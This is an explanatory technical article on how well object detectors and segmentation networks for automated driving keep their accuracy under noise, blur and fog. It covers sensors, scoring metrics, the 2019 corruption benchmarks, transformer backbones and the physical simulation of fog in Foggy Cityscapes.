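# Corruption robustness of object detectors and segmentation models in driving perception

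## How driving perception works and how its accuracy is measured

Driving perception is the part of a vehicle's software that turns sensor data into a description of nearby objects, lanes and drivable space. The data come from cameras, radar and LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. Neural networks do most of the interpreting, and engineers train them on recorded drives that people have labelled by hand. Some of the best-known recordings show almost only dry roads in daylight. Fog, rain, snow, darkness, glare and dirt on a lens all degrade the data, which causes the networks to make more mistakes. Corruption robustness is how much of their accuracy the networks keep when the data are degraded in these ways.

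The consequences of a perception error depend on who is supervising. Driver assistance, such as emergency braking and lane-centring cruise control, requires a human to watch the road the whole time, even while the car steers and brakes by itself. In automated driving, the system monitors the road within its operational design domain, the conditions (including weather and light) for which its maker designed it. SAE International, an engineering body, numbers the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance, and levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. If a driver-assistance system misses a pedestrian in fog, the driver may still brake. At level 3 a person has to take over on request, which helps only if the system detects in time that its sensors no longer deliver usable data. At levels 4 and 5 the system cannot rely on a person to take over.

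### From one frame to the brakes

A car travelling at 50 km/h will reach a pedestrian 30 metres ahead in a little over two seconds. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes research cars whose cameras deliver an image of 1600 by 900 pixels twelve times a second, so software on such a car gets about 25 images in which to find the pedestrian.

A 2D object detector passes each image through a backbone, a large network that turns pixels into a coarser grid of features, and then through a smaller head that turns the features into boxes. For each box, the detector outputs the corner coordinates, a class such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards duplicates and boxes below a confidence threshold. The remaining boxes give each object's direction but not its distance, which has to come from a second camera, another type of sensor, or an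 estimate based on the box's size and position.

A semantic segmentation network outputs a class for every pixel. It does not separate individuals, so two people standing close together form one patch of "person". It is well suited to things that fit badly into a box, such as road surface, pavement, vegetation and sky. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adds a variant in which the network marks the drivable area, split into the lane the car is in and the lanes it could move into. The two kinds of lane look identical, so the network has to use the surrounding scene to tell them apart.

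A 3D detector outputs a box for each object, giving its centre, length, width and height in metres, its heading and, on some benchmarks, its speed. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts these detectors by input into camera-only, LiDAR-only and multi-modal. Camera-only detectors have the most difficulty estimating distance, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image. Many carmakers still favour them because they cost less, particularly those that project several cameras' images into one bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings from above.

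Tracking software then links the boxes from frame to frame, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planner chooses a path and a speed. Emergency braking is simpler. The system divides the distance to an object by the closing speed to get the time left before a collision, and brakes if that time falls below a set limit. One missed frame hardly matters because the tracker can bridge a gap of a twelfth of a second, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres during a full second of missed frames.

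### What each sensor measures

A camera records light that the scene reflects or emits. The lens focuses the light on a chip, a colour filter lets each pixel record only red, green or blue, and a processor fills in the missing colours and compresses the range of brightness. The image therefore depends on the available light and the path it takes to the chip. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists problems such as glare, low sun, condensation and raindrops on the lens, and the loss of contrast in fog. At night the chip collects little light, so noise makes up more of the signal.

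A LiDAR typically sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to reach a pedestrian 30 metres away and return. The 64-beam scanner that Geiger, Lenz and colleagues used in *Vision meets Robotics* collected about 1.3 million points a second, each accurate to 2 centimetres. The points thin out quickly with distance; in nuScenes, an object 3 metres away can contain 12,000 points, while one at 80 metres contains at most 100. The scanner supplies its own light, so darkness does not affect it. Fog, rain and snow scatter and absorb the pulses, which shortens the range and thins the point cloud, and the drops and flakes can also return false echoes. Dirt or ice on the scanner's window blocks the beam, very dark surfaces absorb it, and pulses from other cars' LiDARs add false points.

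Radar emits radio waves, usually at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and measures range, angle and, from the Doppler shift of the echo, relative speed. The waves are about 4 millimetres long, far larger than a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. Caesar and colleagues give radar a range of 200 to 300 metres, against 50 to 150 for LiDAR, but with far fewer returns and poorer localisation. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) likewise describes radar as the more robust sensor but with only coarse geometry. Possenti and colleagues point out that water and dirt on the radar's cover weaken the signal, and that repeated reflections from the surroundings cause detections of objects that do not exist. The claim in *AD²* (2026) that radar performance is independent of light and weather is therefore too strong.

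Possenti and colleagues use the word "fault" for all of this, but note that a raindrop is not a fault under the strict definition in the industry's standards. The sensor works as designed, but the design is insufficient, so the problem falls under a separate standard on the safety of the intended functionality.

### Scoring boxes and pixels

The basic measure of how well a prediction matches the truth is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if the true box is 10 units wide and 20 high, and the detector outputs a box of the same size shifted sideways by 5, each box covers 200 units and they share 100. Together they cover 200 + 200 − 100 = 300, so the IoU is 1/3. Under the common rule that a match needs an IoU of at least 0.5, this counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though the predicted box looks reasonably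 close.

For segmentation, the same ratio is computed over pixels. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) define it as IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN), with true positives, false positives and false negatives counted over the whole test set. If a network finds 900 of 1,000 "person" pixels and also labels 300 road pixels as "person", its IoU for that class is 900/1,300, or 69%. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over classes, so road and sky count no more than bicycles, even though they cover more pixels. Within a class, though, large objects still dominate, and one pedestrian next to the car can outweigh a dozen in the distance. Cordts and colleagues therefore offer a second score that reweights pixels by object size. The reference labels also contain some noise. Two annotators who labelled the same 30 images agreed on 96% of pixels.

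Measuring a detector's accuracy also requires precision, the share of output boxes that match a real object, and recall, the share of real objects that have a matching box. If the data contains 10 pedestrians and the detector outputs 8 boxes, 6 of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. At a lower confidence threshold, the detector might output 20 boxes, 9 of them correct, for a precision of 45% and a recall of 90%. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies over all its values. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, though many papers write AP for a figure that already averages over classes and several IoU thresholds.

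AP uses confidence scores only to rank the boxes. A car, however, keeps only the boxes above a fixed confidence threshold, which its engineers probably chose using mostly clear-weather data. If fog lowers every confidence score by the same factor, AP doesn't change, but the car starts to miss pedestrians whose boxes fall below the threshold. AP also treats frames independently, so ten scattered misses count the same as ten in a row. Caesar and colleagues addressed this second problem by adding a tracking score for the longest gap in which a system loses an object.

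Caesar and colleagues also changed the matching rule for nuScenes. A prediction counts as a match if its centre is close enough to the true centre, and mAP is averaged over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. They made the change because pedestrians and bicycles scored zero under the usual IoU rule. A pedestrian takes up so little of the ground plane that a predicted box half a metre or so off may not overlap the true box at all. Researchers still use the centre-distance rule. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) defends it by arguing that sparse LiDAR often cannot support an exact estimate of an object's extent.

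The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with five errors, which Caesar and colleagues measure only on matched boxes:

NDS = [5 × mAP + the sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error))] / 10

Two detectors from their comparison show how it behaves. PointPillars uses LiDAR, MonoDIS single camera images.

| | PointPillars | MonoDIS |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| Position error | 0.52 m | 0.74 m |
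| Size error (1 − IoU) | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Heading error | 0.50 rad | 0.55 rad |
| Speed error | 0.32 m/s | 1.55 m/s |
| Attribute error (e.g. sitting or standing) | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| NDS | 45.3% | 38.4% |

MonoDIS and the LiDAR detector find objects about equally well, but the LiDAR detector estimates position and especially speed more accurately. Because the NDS formula caps the error terms, MonoDIS already gets zero credit for speed at an error of 1.55 m/s, and NDS cannot register any further decline on that term. Bad weather can even lower the measured errors, because if the detector misses the distant objects, only the easier matches remain.

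PointPillars and MonoDIS have nearly the same mAP, but this average over classes doesn't show how much their accuracy differs by class. PointPillars reached an AP of 59.7% on pedestrians against 37.0% for MonoDIS, but only 1.1% on bicycles against 24.5%. Bicycles are thin and return few laser points, but the sensor does not explain the whole gap because MonoDIS also had extra training on rare classes.

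### Four datasets and their weather

Much of the research on robustness starts from four driving datasets. Cityscapes covers 50 cities, mostly German, with 5,000 finely labelled images from 27 of them and 20,000 coarsely labelled images from the other 23. Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not record in adverse weather such as heavy rain or snow, which they thought needed specialised datasets. Geiger and colleagues recorded KITTI's published raw data in and around Karlsruhe, in daytime on five days in September and October 2011, and left night, fog and rain to future work. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with rain in 19.4% of the labelled frames and night in 11.6%. BDD100K contains 100,000 videos from drivers in the United States, about as many by night as by day, each tagged with the weather.

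Weather labels can overstate how much conditions vary in a dataset. *Camera-Radar Perception for Autonomous Vehicles and ADAS* (2023) credits Cityscapes with varied weather, which given the recording policy can mean little more than sun and cloud. Even that much variation shows up in the scores. A network that Cordts and colleagues trained as a check scored 4.5 percentage points higher on images from cold days than on the whole test set, and they suspect this is because overcast skies soften the light. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) notes that BDD100K images tagged "rainy" often show only a wet road.

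BDD100K gives a first indication of why accuracy falls. Yu and colleagues trained the same detector on 30,000 daytime images and, separately, on 30,000 images from other hours. The daytime model scored an AP of 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on the others, a loss of 7 points. The lack of non-daytime training images seems to explain only part of this loss. On the non-daytime test, the model trained only on non-daytime images reached 25.3, and a model trained on a random mix reached 26.0, which recovered about a third of the loss. The rest presumably comes from information missing from dark images. However, night scenes may also differ in traffic and in the number of small objects, so the day and night scores are not strictly comparable.

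### Corruptions, real weather and attacks

Researchers test robustness in three ways that are easy to confuse. The first uses artificial corruptions, which are changes that a program makes to clean data, such as noise, blur or synthetic snow, usually at several levels of severity. The scene and its labels stay the same, so the whole difference in score comes from the corruption. Michaelis and colleagues, for instance, report the mean score over a set of corruptions (mPC) and that mean as a fraction of the score on clean data (rPC).

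A test in real adverse conditions uses recordings made in fog, rain, snow or at night. It covers effects that a filter applied to images of a dry street leaves out, such as reflections on wet asphalt, headlights, spray and umbrellas. But the scene changes along with the weather, so a lower score may partly reflect harder traffic.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker designs, using the network's internal calculations, to cause as much error as possible. A typical digital attack changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. Weather changes an image far more, but those changes are not tailored to a particular network's weak points. A model can therefore work well in heavy fog and fail under a barely noticeable attack, and a defence against one kind of attack may not help in the rain.

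*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares the robustness of 61 detectors and 76 segmentation models to adversarial attacks and corruptions. It reports no correlation between the two kinds of robustness among detectors, but this is weak evidence because every detector did so badly on its worst corruption. The usual attack made nearly all the segmentation models fail completely. Under a milder attack, the correlation for these models was positive but not strong.

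The link between artificial corruptions and real weather looks closer. For models trained on Cityscapes, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) finds a very strong correlation between scores on artificial corruptions and scores on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. A correlation across models helps an engineer pick the better of two networks, but it does not show how accurate either will remain in real fog.

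## Fifteen artificial corruptions applied to detection and segmentation datasets

In 2019 two German research groups measured how much accuracy perception networks lose when a program degrades their input images. Michaelis and colleagues in Tübingen tested object detectors, and Kamann and Rother in Heidelberg tested segmentation networks in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. Both groups borrowed most of their corruptions from ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018). The 2019 networks are out of date, but researchers still use the corrupted images and the scores.

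### Seventy-five degraded versions of every image

The Tübingen benchmark has 15 corruptions in four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic warp, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of the fifteen corruptions are simple operations on pixel values. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every value, impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values, and the frost corruption overlays crops from photographs of frost on the image. The list does not include rain or darkness, although both are common on the road.

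Each corruption has five severity levels, so every test image has 75 degraded versions, and the 500 Cityscapes validation images become 37,500. Michaelis and colleagues corrupted PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, in the same way.

The rules forbid training on any of the 15 corruptions because the aim is to measure how well a network copes with conditions its engineers did not anticipate. Earlier experiments had also shown that training on one kind of distortion hardly helps with others. Engineers can use four extra corruptions for checks during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation. These are not entirely distinct from the 15, since speckle noise resembles shot noise and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur.

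The main score, the mean performance under corruption (mPC), averages over the five severities s and then over the 15 corruptions c:

mPC = 1/15 × Σ_c [ 1/5 × Σ_s P(c, s) ]

P(c, s) is the detector's average precision on images with corruption c at severity s. The relative score divides this mean by the precision on clean images:

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them, has an AP of 36.4 on clean Cityscapes images. Its 75 scores on the corrupted versions average 12.2 (its mPC), which is about a third of its clean AP (its rPC). The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC because a useless detector can still have a high rPC. For example, a detector whose AP falls from 10 to 9 has an rPC of 90%.

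| Faster R-CNN on | Clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The detector is equally accurate on clean COCO and clean Cityscapes, but under corruption it keeps half of its accuracy on COCO and only a third on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that the many small objects in Cityscapes explain the difference, but they did not test this. The explanation is plausible, since a blur that wipes out a pedestrian 15 pixels wide leaves a car that fills half the frame easy to recognise.

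*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tests the small-object explanation more directly, using open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects a text prompt names. On pixelated COCO images, these detectors kept more of their accuracy on objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels than on objects of at most 32 by 32. They also did better when an image contained only one or two objects, while overlap between objects hardly mattered. On 13 other datasets, where only about 10% of objects are 32 by 32 pixels or smaller, compared with 42% in COCO, the detectors kept roughly 60% of their accuracy, nearly twice as much as on COCO. However, pixelation is a rather easy test of this explanation because it erases fine detail first.

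Other factors besides object size probably contribute to the differences between datasets. The PASCAL VOC score counts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5 as correct, while the COCO and Cityscapes scores average over thresholds up to 0.95, so a corruption that merely shifts a box lowers the PASCAL VOC score less. Cityscapes also has only 2,975 training images, against about 115,000 for COCO, and a detector trained on less varied images may well be more fragile.

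### Better backbones help more than better heads

Michaelis and colleagues also used COCO to compare detectors that differ in only one part. Some have a stronger backbone, and others keep the small ResNet-50 backbone but have a more complex head for predicting boxes.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
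| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 57% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 50% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50% |

The corruptions lower Faster R-CNN's AP by about 18 points whichever backbone it has, so most of the clean-image gain from a stronger backbone remains on corrupted images, compared with only about half of the gain from a better head. Faster R-CNN with ResNeXt-101 and Cascade Mask R-CNN have nearly the same AP on clean images, but Faster R-CNN, which has the stronger backbone, is 2.7 points ahead on corrupted ones. These results don't establish the 18-point loss as a general rule, because the loss is not constant across backbones under blur and the backbones compared span only five points of clean AP.

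Michaelis and colleagues' explanation is that a head can only use the features it receives, so if noise has already destroyed a pedestrian's features, no head can recover them. Another of their experiments fits this explanation: using deformable convolutions (filters that adapt their shape to the image) in the backbone raised Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 from 50% to 56% retention. The most robust detector of the time, Hybrid Task Cascade, retained 65%, but it combined a stronger backbone with a better head and extra training data, so its result doesn't show which of these mattered.

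The 2026 results agree with the older ones. Pathak and colleagues compared three large detectors, GLIP-L, MM-Grounding-DINO-L and GLEE-Plus, which have different heads but share the Swin-L backbone. On pixelated COCO images, the detectors kept 67%, 71% and 70% of their accuracy, respectively. GLEE kept only 50% with a ResNet-50 backbone, but 84% with the larger EVA-02. On COCO, robustness correlated only weakly with the amount of pretraining data (0.35 to 0.42, depending on the corruption) and more strongly with model size (0.68 to 0.78).

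It is less clear where in the backbone the damage arises. Pathak and colleagues found that the early layers react most strongly to pixelation and that the features of clean and degraded images become more alike in deeper layers. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports the opposite for a convolutional network, in which the share of stable features shrinks with depth. Both findings may be right, because they concern different networks and rely on different measures of stability.

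### Noise changes fewer pixels than fog and does more damage

Michaelis and colleagues found that the detector did slightly better on PASCAL VOC under the corruptions that changed the image more. They measured the change as the root mean square error (RMSE), a kind of average difference per pixel value, and found a correlation of 0.45 between RMSE and retained accuracy.

For example, adding 40 (out of 255) to every pixel value of a mid-grey image gives an RMSE of 40 but leaves every edge where it was. Turning 3% of the pixels black or white instead gives an RMSE of only about 22 but fills the image with specks. Fog and brightness resemble the uniform change, while impulse noise, which was among the most harmful corruptions, resembles the specks.

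This is probably because many of the small filters in the first layers of a convolutional network respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. A uniform shift in pixel values doesn't change these differences, but each isolated white pixel creates several false ones.

Michaelis and colleagues also tried structural similarity, which compares local patterns and is closer to how people judge image quality. The correlation was in the expected direction but again weak, at 0.48. With only 15 corruptions, the two correlations are strong evidence only that no simple measure of image change predicts the damage well.

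The severity levels are hard to interpret. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much each level of each corruption distorts an image. Level 3 of one corruption can be far stronger than level 3 of another, and the steps are uneven even within one corruption. Two software packages that offer "Gaussian blur" apply different amounts of it at the same level. Becker and colleagues present their measurements as descriptions of the distortion, not as predictions of how hard the detector's task becomes.

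The choice of corruptions also affects how fragile a detector appears. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), four recent detectors all lost accuracy steadily as severity rose. Corruptions designed to test robustness generally reduced accuracy more than distortions from image-quality research, which imitate flaws a viewer might notice in a photograph.

### Segmentation, and more realistic cameras

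Kamann and Rother thought the ImageNet-C corruptions lacked realism. They kept 16 of them, including the four that the Tübingen group reserved for validation, and added three that imitate real cameras, for a total of 19. Two of the additions are the barrel distortion of a wide-angle lens and a lens blur, computed with optical design software, that grows towards the edges of the image as it does in a real lens.

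The third addition is a noise model that depends on brightness. Photographs from real cameras are noisier in dark regions, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong across the image. Kamann and Rother therefore add random variation in brightness and colour, with more of it in darker pixels. They do this in linear colour space, where pixel values are proportional to the amount of light.

They studied DeepLabv3+ most closely, training it on clean images only. The first row below gives its mIoU on Cityscapes with its best backbone, Xception-71. The other two rows show the results of changing one component and retraining the network.

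| DeepLabv3+ | Clean | Lens blur | Fog | Brightness-dependent noise | Snow | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.6 | 76.4 | 64.1 | 50.2 | 18.8 | 14.9 | 10.8 |
| Without atrous convolutions | 77.9 | 76.1 | 61.1 | 43.2 | 18.2 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| With Dense Prediction Cell | 78.8 | 76.9 | 64.0 | 42.4 | 14.4 | 7.3 | 2.8 |

Noise did so much damage that Kamann and Rother averaged its scores over only the three mildest levels, while they averaged the other five-level corruptions over all five. The noise scores therefore make the network look more robust to noise than it is.

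Realistic lens blur lowers the score by only about 2 points, compared with 18 for the standard Gaussian blur. However, it models the small flaws of a lens in focus, and an out-of-focus lens would do more harm. The brightness-dependent noise also looks much less harmful than Gaussian noise, but the two differ in both strength and pattern, so the scores do not show which made the difference. Cityscapes also consists of daytime images. At night, most of an image is dark, so the same noise model would affect nearly all of it.

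Kamann and Rother noticed that the most harmful corruptions (noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression) destroy fine texture, while blur and changes in brightness or contrast preserve more of it. They suspected that networks rely too much on texture and too little on shape. The same idea led the Tübingen group to train detectors on images repainted in the style of artworks.

An atrous convolution leaves gaps between the pixels it reads, so it covers a wider area with the same number of weights. Kamann and Rother argue that this helps against blur, because neighbouring pixels in a blurred image are nearly identical and skipping some gives the filter more information. Removing these convolutions lowered the score under defocus blur from 60.9 to 57.9. It also halved the score under Gaussian noise, which the argument about blur does not explain.

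An automated search for the design with the highest accuracy on clean images produced the Dense Prediction Cell, a module that combines features at several scales. It raised the clean score by 0.2 points but cut the score by half under Gaussian noise and by three quarters under impulse noise. Kamann and Rother conclude that the search overfitted to clean data. Removing the multi-scale module altogether lowered the clean score to 73.9 but raised the score under Gaussian noise to 18.5.

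These results depend on the dataset, so they are not general design rules. On PASCAL VOC, atrous convolutions did not protect against blur, perhaps because the dataset has few small, distant objects. On ADE20K, a third dataset with 150 classes, none of the changes affected robustness much. The findings are now mainly of historical interest because newer architectures have surpassed this one.

### Transformers are more robust, but not immune

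Since about 2021, many of the best perception networks have used a transformer as the backbone, which can combine information from distant parts of the image in early layers, while a convolutional network does so only in later ones. *SegFormer* (2021) presented such a network for segmentation and tested it on the 16 ImageNet-C corruptions from the Heidelberg study. The largest version, SegFormer-B5, scored 82.4 mIoU on clean Cityscapes images, less than 4 points above DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71, but the gap was far larger under corruption. SegFormer-B5 scored 57.8 under Gaussian noise, 78.5 in fog and 40.7 in snow. Averaged over all 16 corruptions, it kept 80% of its clean score, while DeepLabv3+ kept 55%.

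That comparison reused the 2019 scores without retraining the older networks, so better training may explain part of the gain. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* is broader and often tests the same architecture with several backbones. In both tasks, transformer backbones did better under corruption than convolutional ones. For example, the detectors DINO and DDQ-DETR were relatively robust with a large Swin transformer but did very poorly with ResNet-50. The number of parameters had only a moderate effect. Among detectors, the modern convolutional backbone ConvNeXt-B came close to the transformers, which suggests that the transformer design alone does not explain their advantage.

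Networks with older backbones have hardly become more robust. In *Suppress and Diversify*, DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone falls from 78.6 on clean Cityscapes images to 36.2 on corrupted ones. Mask2Former, which has a transformer in its head but uses the same backbone here, falls from 79.3 to 40.8. On COCO, Faster R-CNN drops from 37.6 to 17.5, about as steeply as in 2019, and the compact detector YOLOv8s drops from 46.1 to 25.5.

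Small networks matter for driving because a car has limited computing power and must process each image in a fraction of a second. However, they tend to be more fragile than large ones. In tests by Pathak and colleagues, the smallest version of YOLO-World, a detector built for speed, kept 14% of its accuracy on pixelated images, while the largest kept 27%.

### What an average hides

An average over severity levels can hide a complete failure at the highest ones. Suppose one detector has an AP of 36 at the three mildest levels and 0 at the two strongest, while another has 22 at the three mildest and 21 at the two strongest. Both average 21.6, but only the second is useful in severe conditions. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports such failures in Grounding-DINO, an open-vocabulary detector whose AP on COCO approaches zero at high levels of pixelation and of all three kinds of noise.

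An average over corruptions has the same problem. In the Heidelberg results, for example, GSCNN and DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone have nearly the same average over the 16 ImageNet-C corruptions, 40.0 and 39.4.

| | Clean | Fog | Brightness | JPEG | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ (ResNet-101) | 77.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 13.9 | 39.4 |
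| GSCNN | 80.9 | 67.9 | 75.9 | 12.0 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The two networks have similar averages, but GSCNN is clearly better in fog and bright light and almost useless on noisy or heavily compressed images.

The mPC also gives every corruption the same weight, so an elastic warp, which hardly ever happens to a camera on a car, counts as much as fog. In addition, a corruption that defeats nearly every network barely affects the ranking, because all the scores are close to zero. Hendrycks and Dietterich corrected for differences in difficulty by dividing a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Kamann and Rother adapted this to segmentation, with the small MobileNet-V2 backbone as the reference:

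CD = Σ_s (1 − mIoU of the network) / Σ_s (1 − mIoU of the reference)

In fog, Xception-71 scores 64.1 and the reference network, MobileNet-V2, scores 47.4. The corruption degradation (CD) is the ratio of their errors, 35.9/52.6, or 68%. In snow the scores are 18.8 and 13.7, which gives a CD of 94%. The larger backbone's error is therefore about a third lower than the reference network's in fog but only 6% lower in snow. Dividing by the reference network's error makes corruptions easier to compare, but averaging CD over all of them still hides such differences.

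The alternative in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* is to report the worst case, the lowest score over all corruptions at severity 3. This is a more natural measure for safety, because good results on JPEG compression don't help a car in thick fog. But the worst case depends heavily on which corruptions the test includes and how strong severity 3 is for each.

Besides the 15 standard corruptions, the detector test included eight that take the depth of the scene into account. All 61 detectors failed almost completely on the depth-based versions of fog and motion blur, so their worst-case scores were all very low and differed little. Fog is fairly mild among the standard corruptions, but it became one of the worst when it depended on distance. The failure may mean that current detectors cannot cope with such fog, which is the benchmark paper's interpretation, or that level 3 removes so much of the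 image that nobody could find the objects. Testing people on the same images would help to tell which.

The ranking of the methods hardly depends on which number is used, since the main findings in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* also hold for averages. Neither number is enough to decide whether a particular network is safe to use. An engineer needs the score for each corruption at each severity, and the worst score under the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive.

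## Foggy Cityscapes and the physical simulation of fog, rain and snow

The severity levels of ImageNet-C have no physical unit, so an engineer cannot look up which level matches 150 metres of visibility. A simulation based on the optics of fog avoids this problem. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, built one for camera images and used it to add fog to Cityscapes, creating Foggy Cityscapes. Other researchers have since simulated rain in camera images and fog and snow in LiDAR data, and the newest programs generate weather with neural networks instead of equations.

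### What fog does to a pixel

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. Every metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light that is left, and the attenuation coefficient β gives this rate. The share t of an object's light that reaches a camera at distance d is therefore

t = exp(−βd)

The droplets also scatter daylight towards the camera, which adds a whitish veil. A thin layer of thickness dx at distance x adds βL dx of light, where L is the airlight, the colour of fog too thick to see through. A share exp(−βx) of that light gets to the camera. Adding up all the layers between the camera and the object gives L(1 − t), so

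observed colour = scene colour × t + airlight × (1 − t)

Suppose β is 0.02 per metre and a pedestrian stands 50 metres away, so t = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. On a brightness scale from 0 to 100, the pedestrian's coat is 10, the wall just behind is 40 and the airlight is 90. In the foggy image, the coat is 61 and the wall is 72. The difference has shrunk from 30 to 11, the same factor of 0.37.

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance d at which transmittance, t = exp(−βd), falls to 0.05. That distance is 2.996/β, so attenuation coefficients (β) of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. All three count as fog, which is defined as visibility below one kilometre.

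The model assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that the airlight is the same across the image. The second assumption generally holds only by day, because at night the light comes from headlights and street lamps. Sunny photographs are also unsuitable, because their hard shadows remain visible under the added fog. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only images with an overcast sky and a plausible airlight estimate, which left 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled training and validation images in Cityscapes. They also added fog to 20,000 coarsely labelled images without this check.

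### Errors in depth become errors in fog

The formula needs a distance for every pixel. Cityscapes comes with distance estimates from a stereo camera. Software finds the same point in the left and right images and calculates its distance from the sideways shift between them. These estimates have large holes and severe errors.

Depth errors matter because t depends exponentially on distance. At β = 0.02, a pedestrian 20 metres away has a t of 0.67. If the depth map puts the pedestrian at 60 metres, t drops to 0.30, and the simulation half hides someone who would still be fairly visible in a real image. An error that covers only part of a person creates a false edge across the body.

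Sakaridis and colleagues first repair the depth map. They discard pixels whose colours differ too much between the two images, and divide the photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour. Where a patch has enough valid depth values, they fit a flat surface to them. They give each remaining patch the surface of a nearby patch with a similar colour. A final filter aligns the fog with the edges in the photograph.

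Repairing the depth maps carefully seems worth the effort. A segmentation network reached an mIoU of 37.8 on 101 real foggy photographs after further training on the simulated fog, up from 34.9. It reached only 36.2 when the fog was simulated from depth maps whose holes were simply filled with the nearest valid depth. The test set is small, so chance may account for part of the difference.

*Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Dense Foggy Scene Understanding* (2018) improves the depth repair by using the hand-drawn labels, which mark the boundaries between objects. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids the repair by adding fog to computer-rendered streets, whose depth is known exactly. This removes the artefacts, but the scenes are no longer photographs.

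### A detector at three levels of visibility

Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, which they had trained on clear Cityscapes images, on three densities of this fog:

| β (per metre) | Visibility | t at 50 m | AP | Share of clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | – | 1 | 36.4 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 0.78 | 30.2 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 0.61 | 25.1 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 0.37 | 18.7 | 51% |

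The detector loses a sixth of its accuracy in fog that would hardly bother a city driver, and half at a visibility of 150 metres. Some of the loss is unavoidable. In the densest fog, an object 150 metres away keeps only 5% of its contrast, so a person could barely see it, but the detector is still penalised for missing it. The clean score is for the full validation set, so the test evidently includes the sunny scenes that Sakaridis and colleagues considered unsuitable. A separate score for each range of distances would be more useful, because a car in the city mostly needs to detect pedestrians within 50 metres.

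The "fog" corruption in ImageNet-C, by contrast, ignores how far away objects are. It uses the diamond-square algorithm to generate a new random cloud-like pattern for every image, as Hendrycks and Dietterich describe in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), the later version of their paper. A pedestrian 5 metres away gets about the same veil as a building at 200 metres, whereas in real fog with 150 metres of visibility the transmittance t would be 0.90 for the pedestrian and 0.02 for the building. The corruption therefore obscures near objects too much and distant ones too little.

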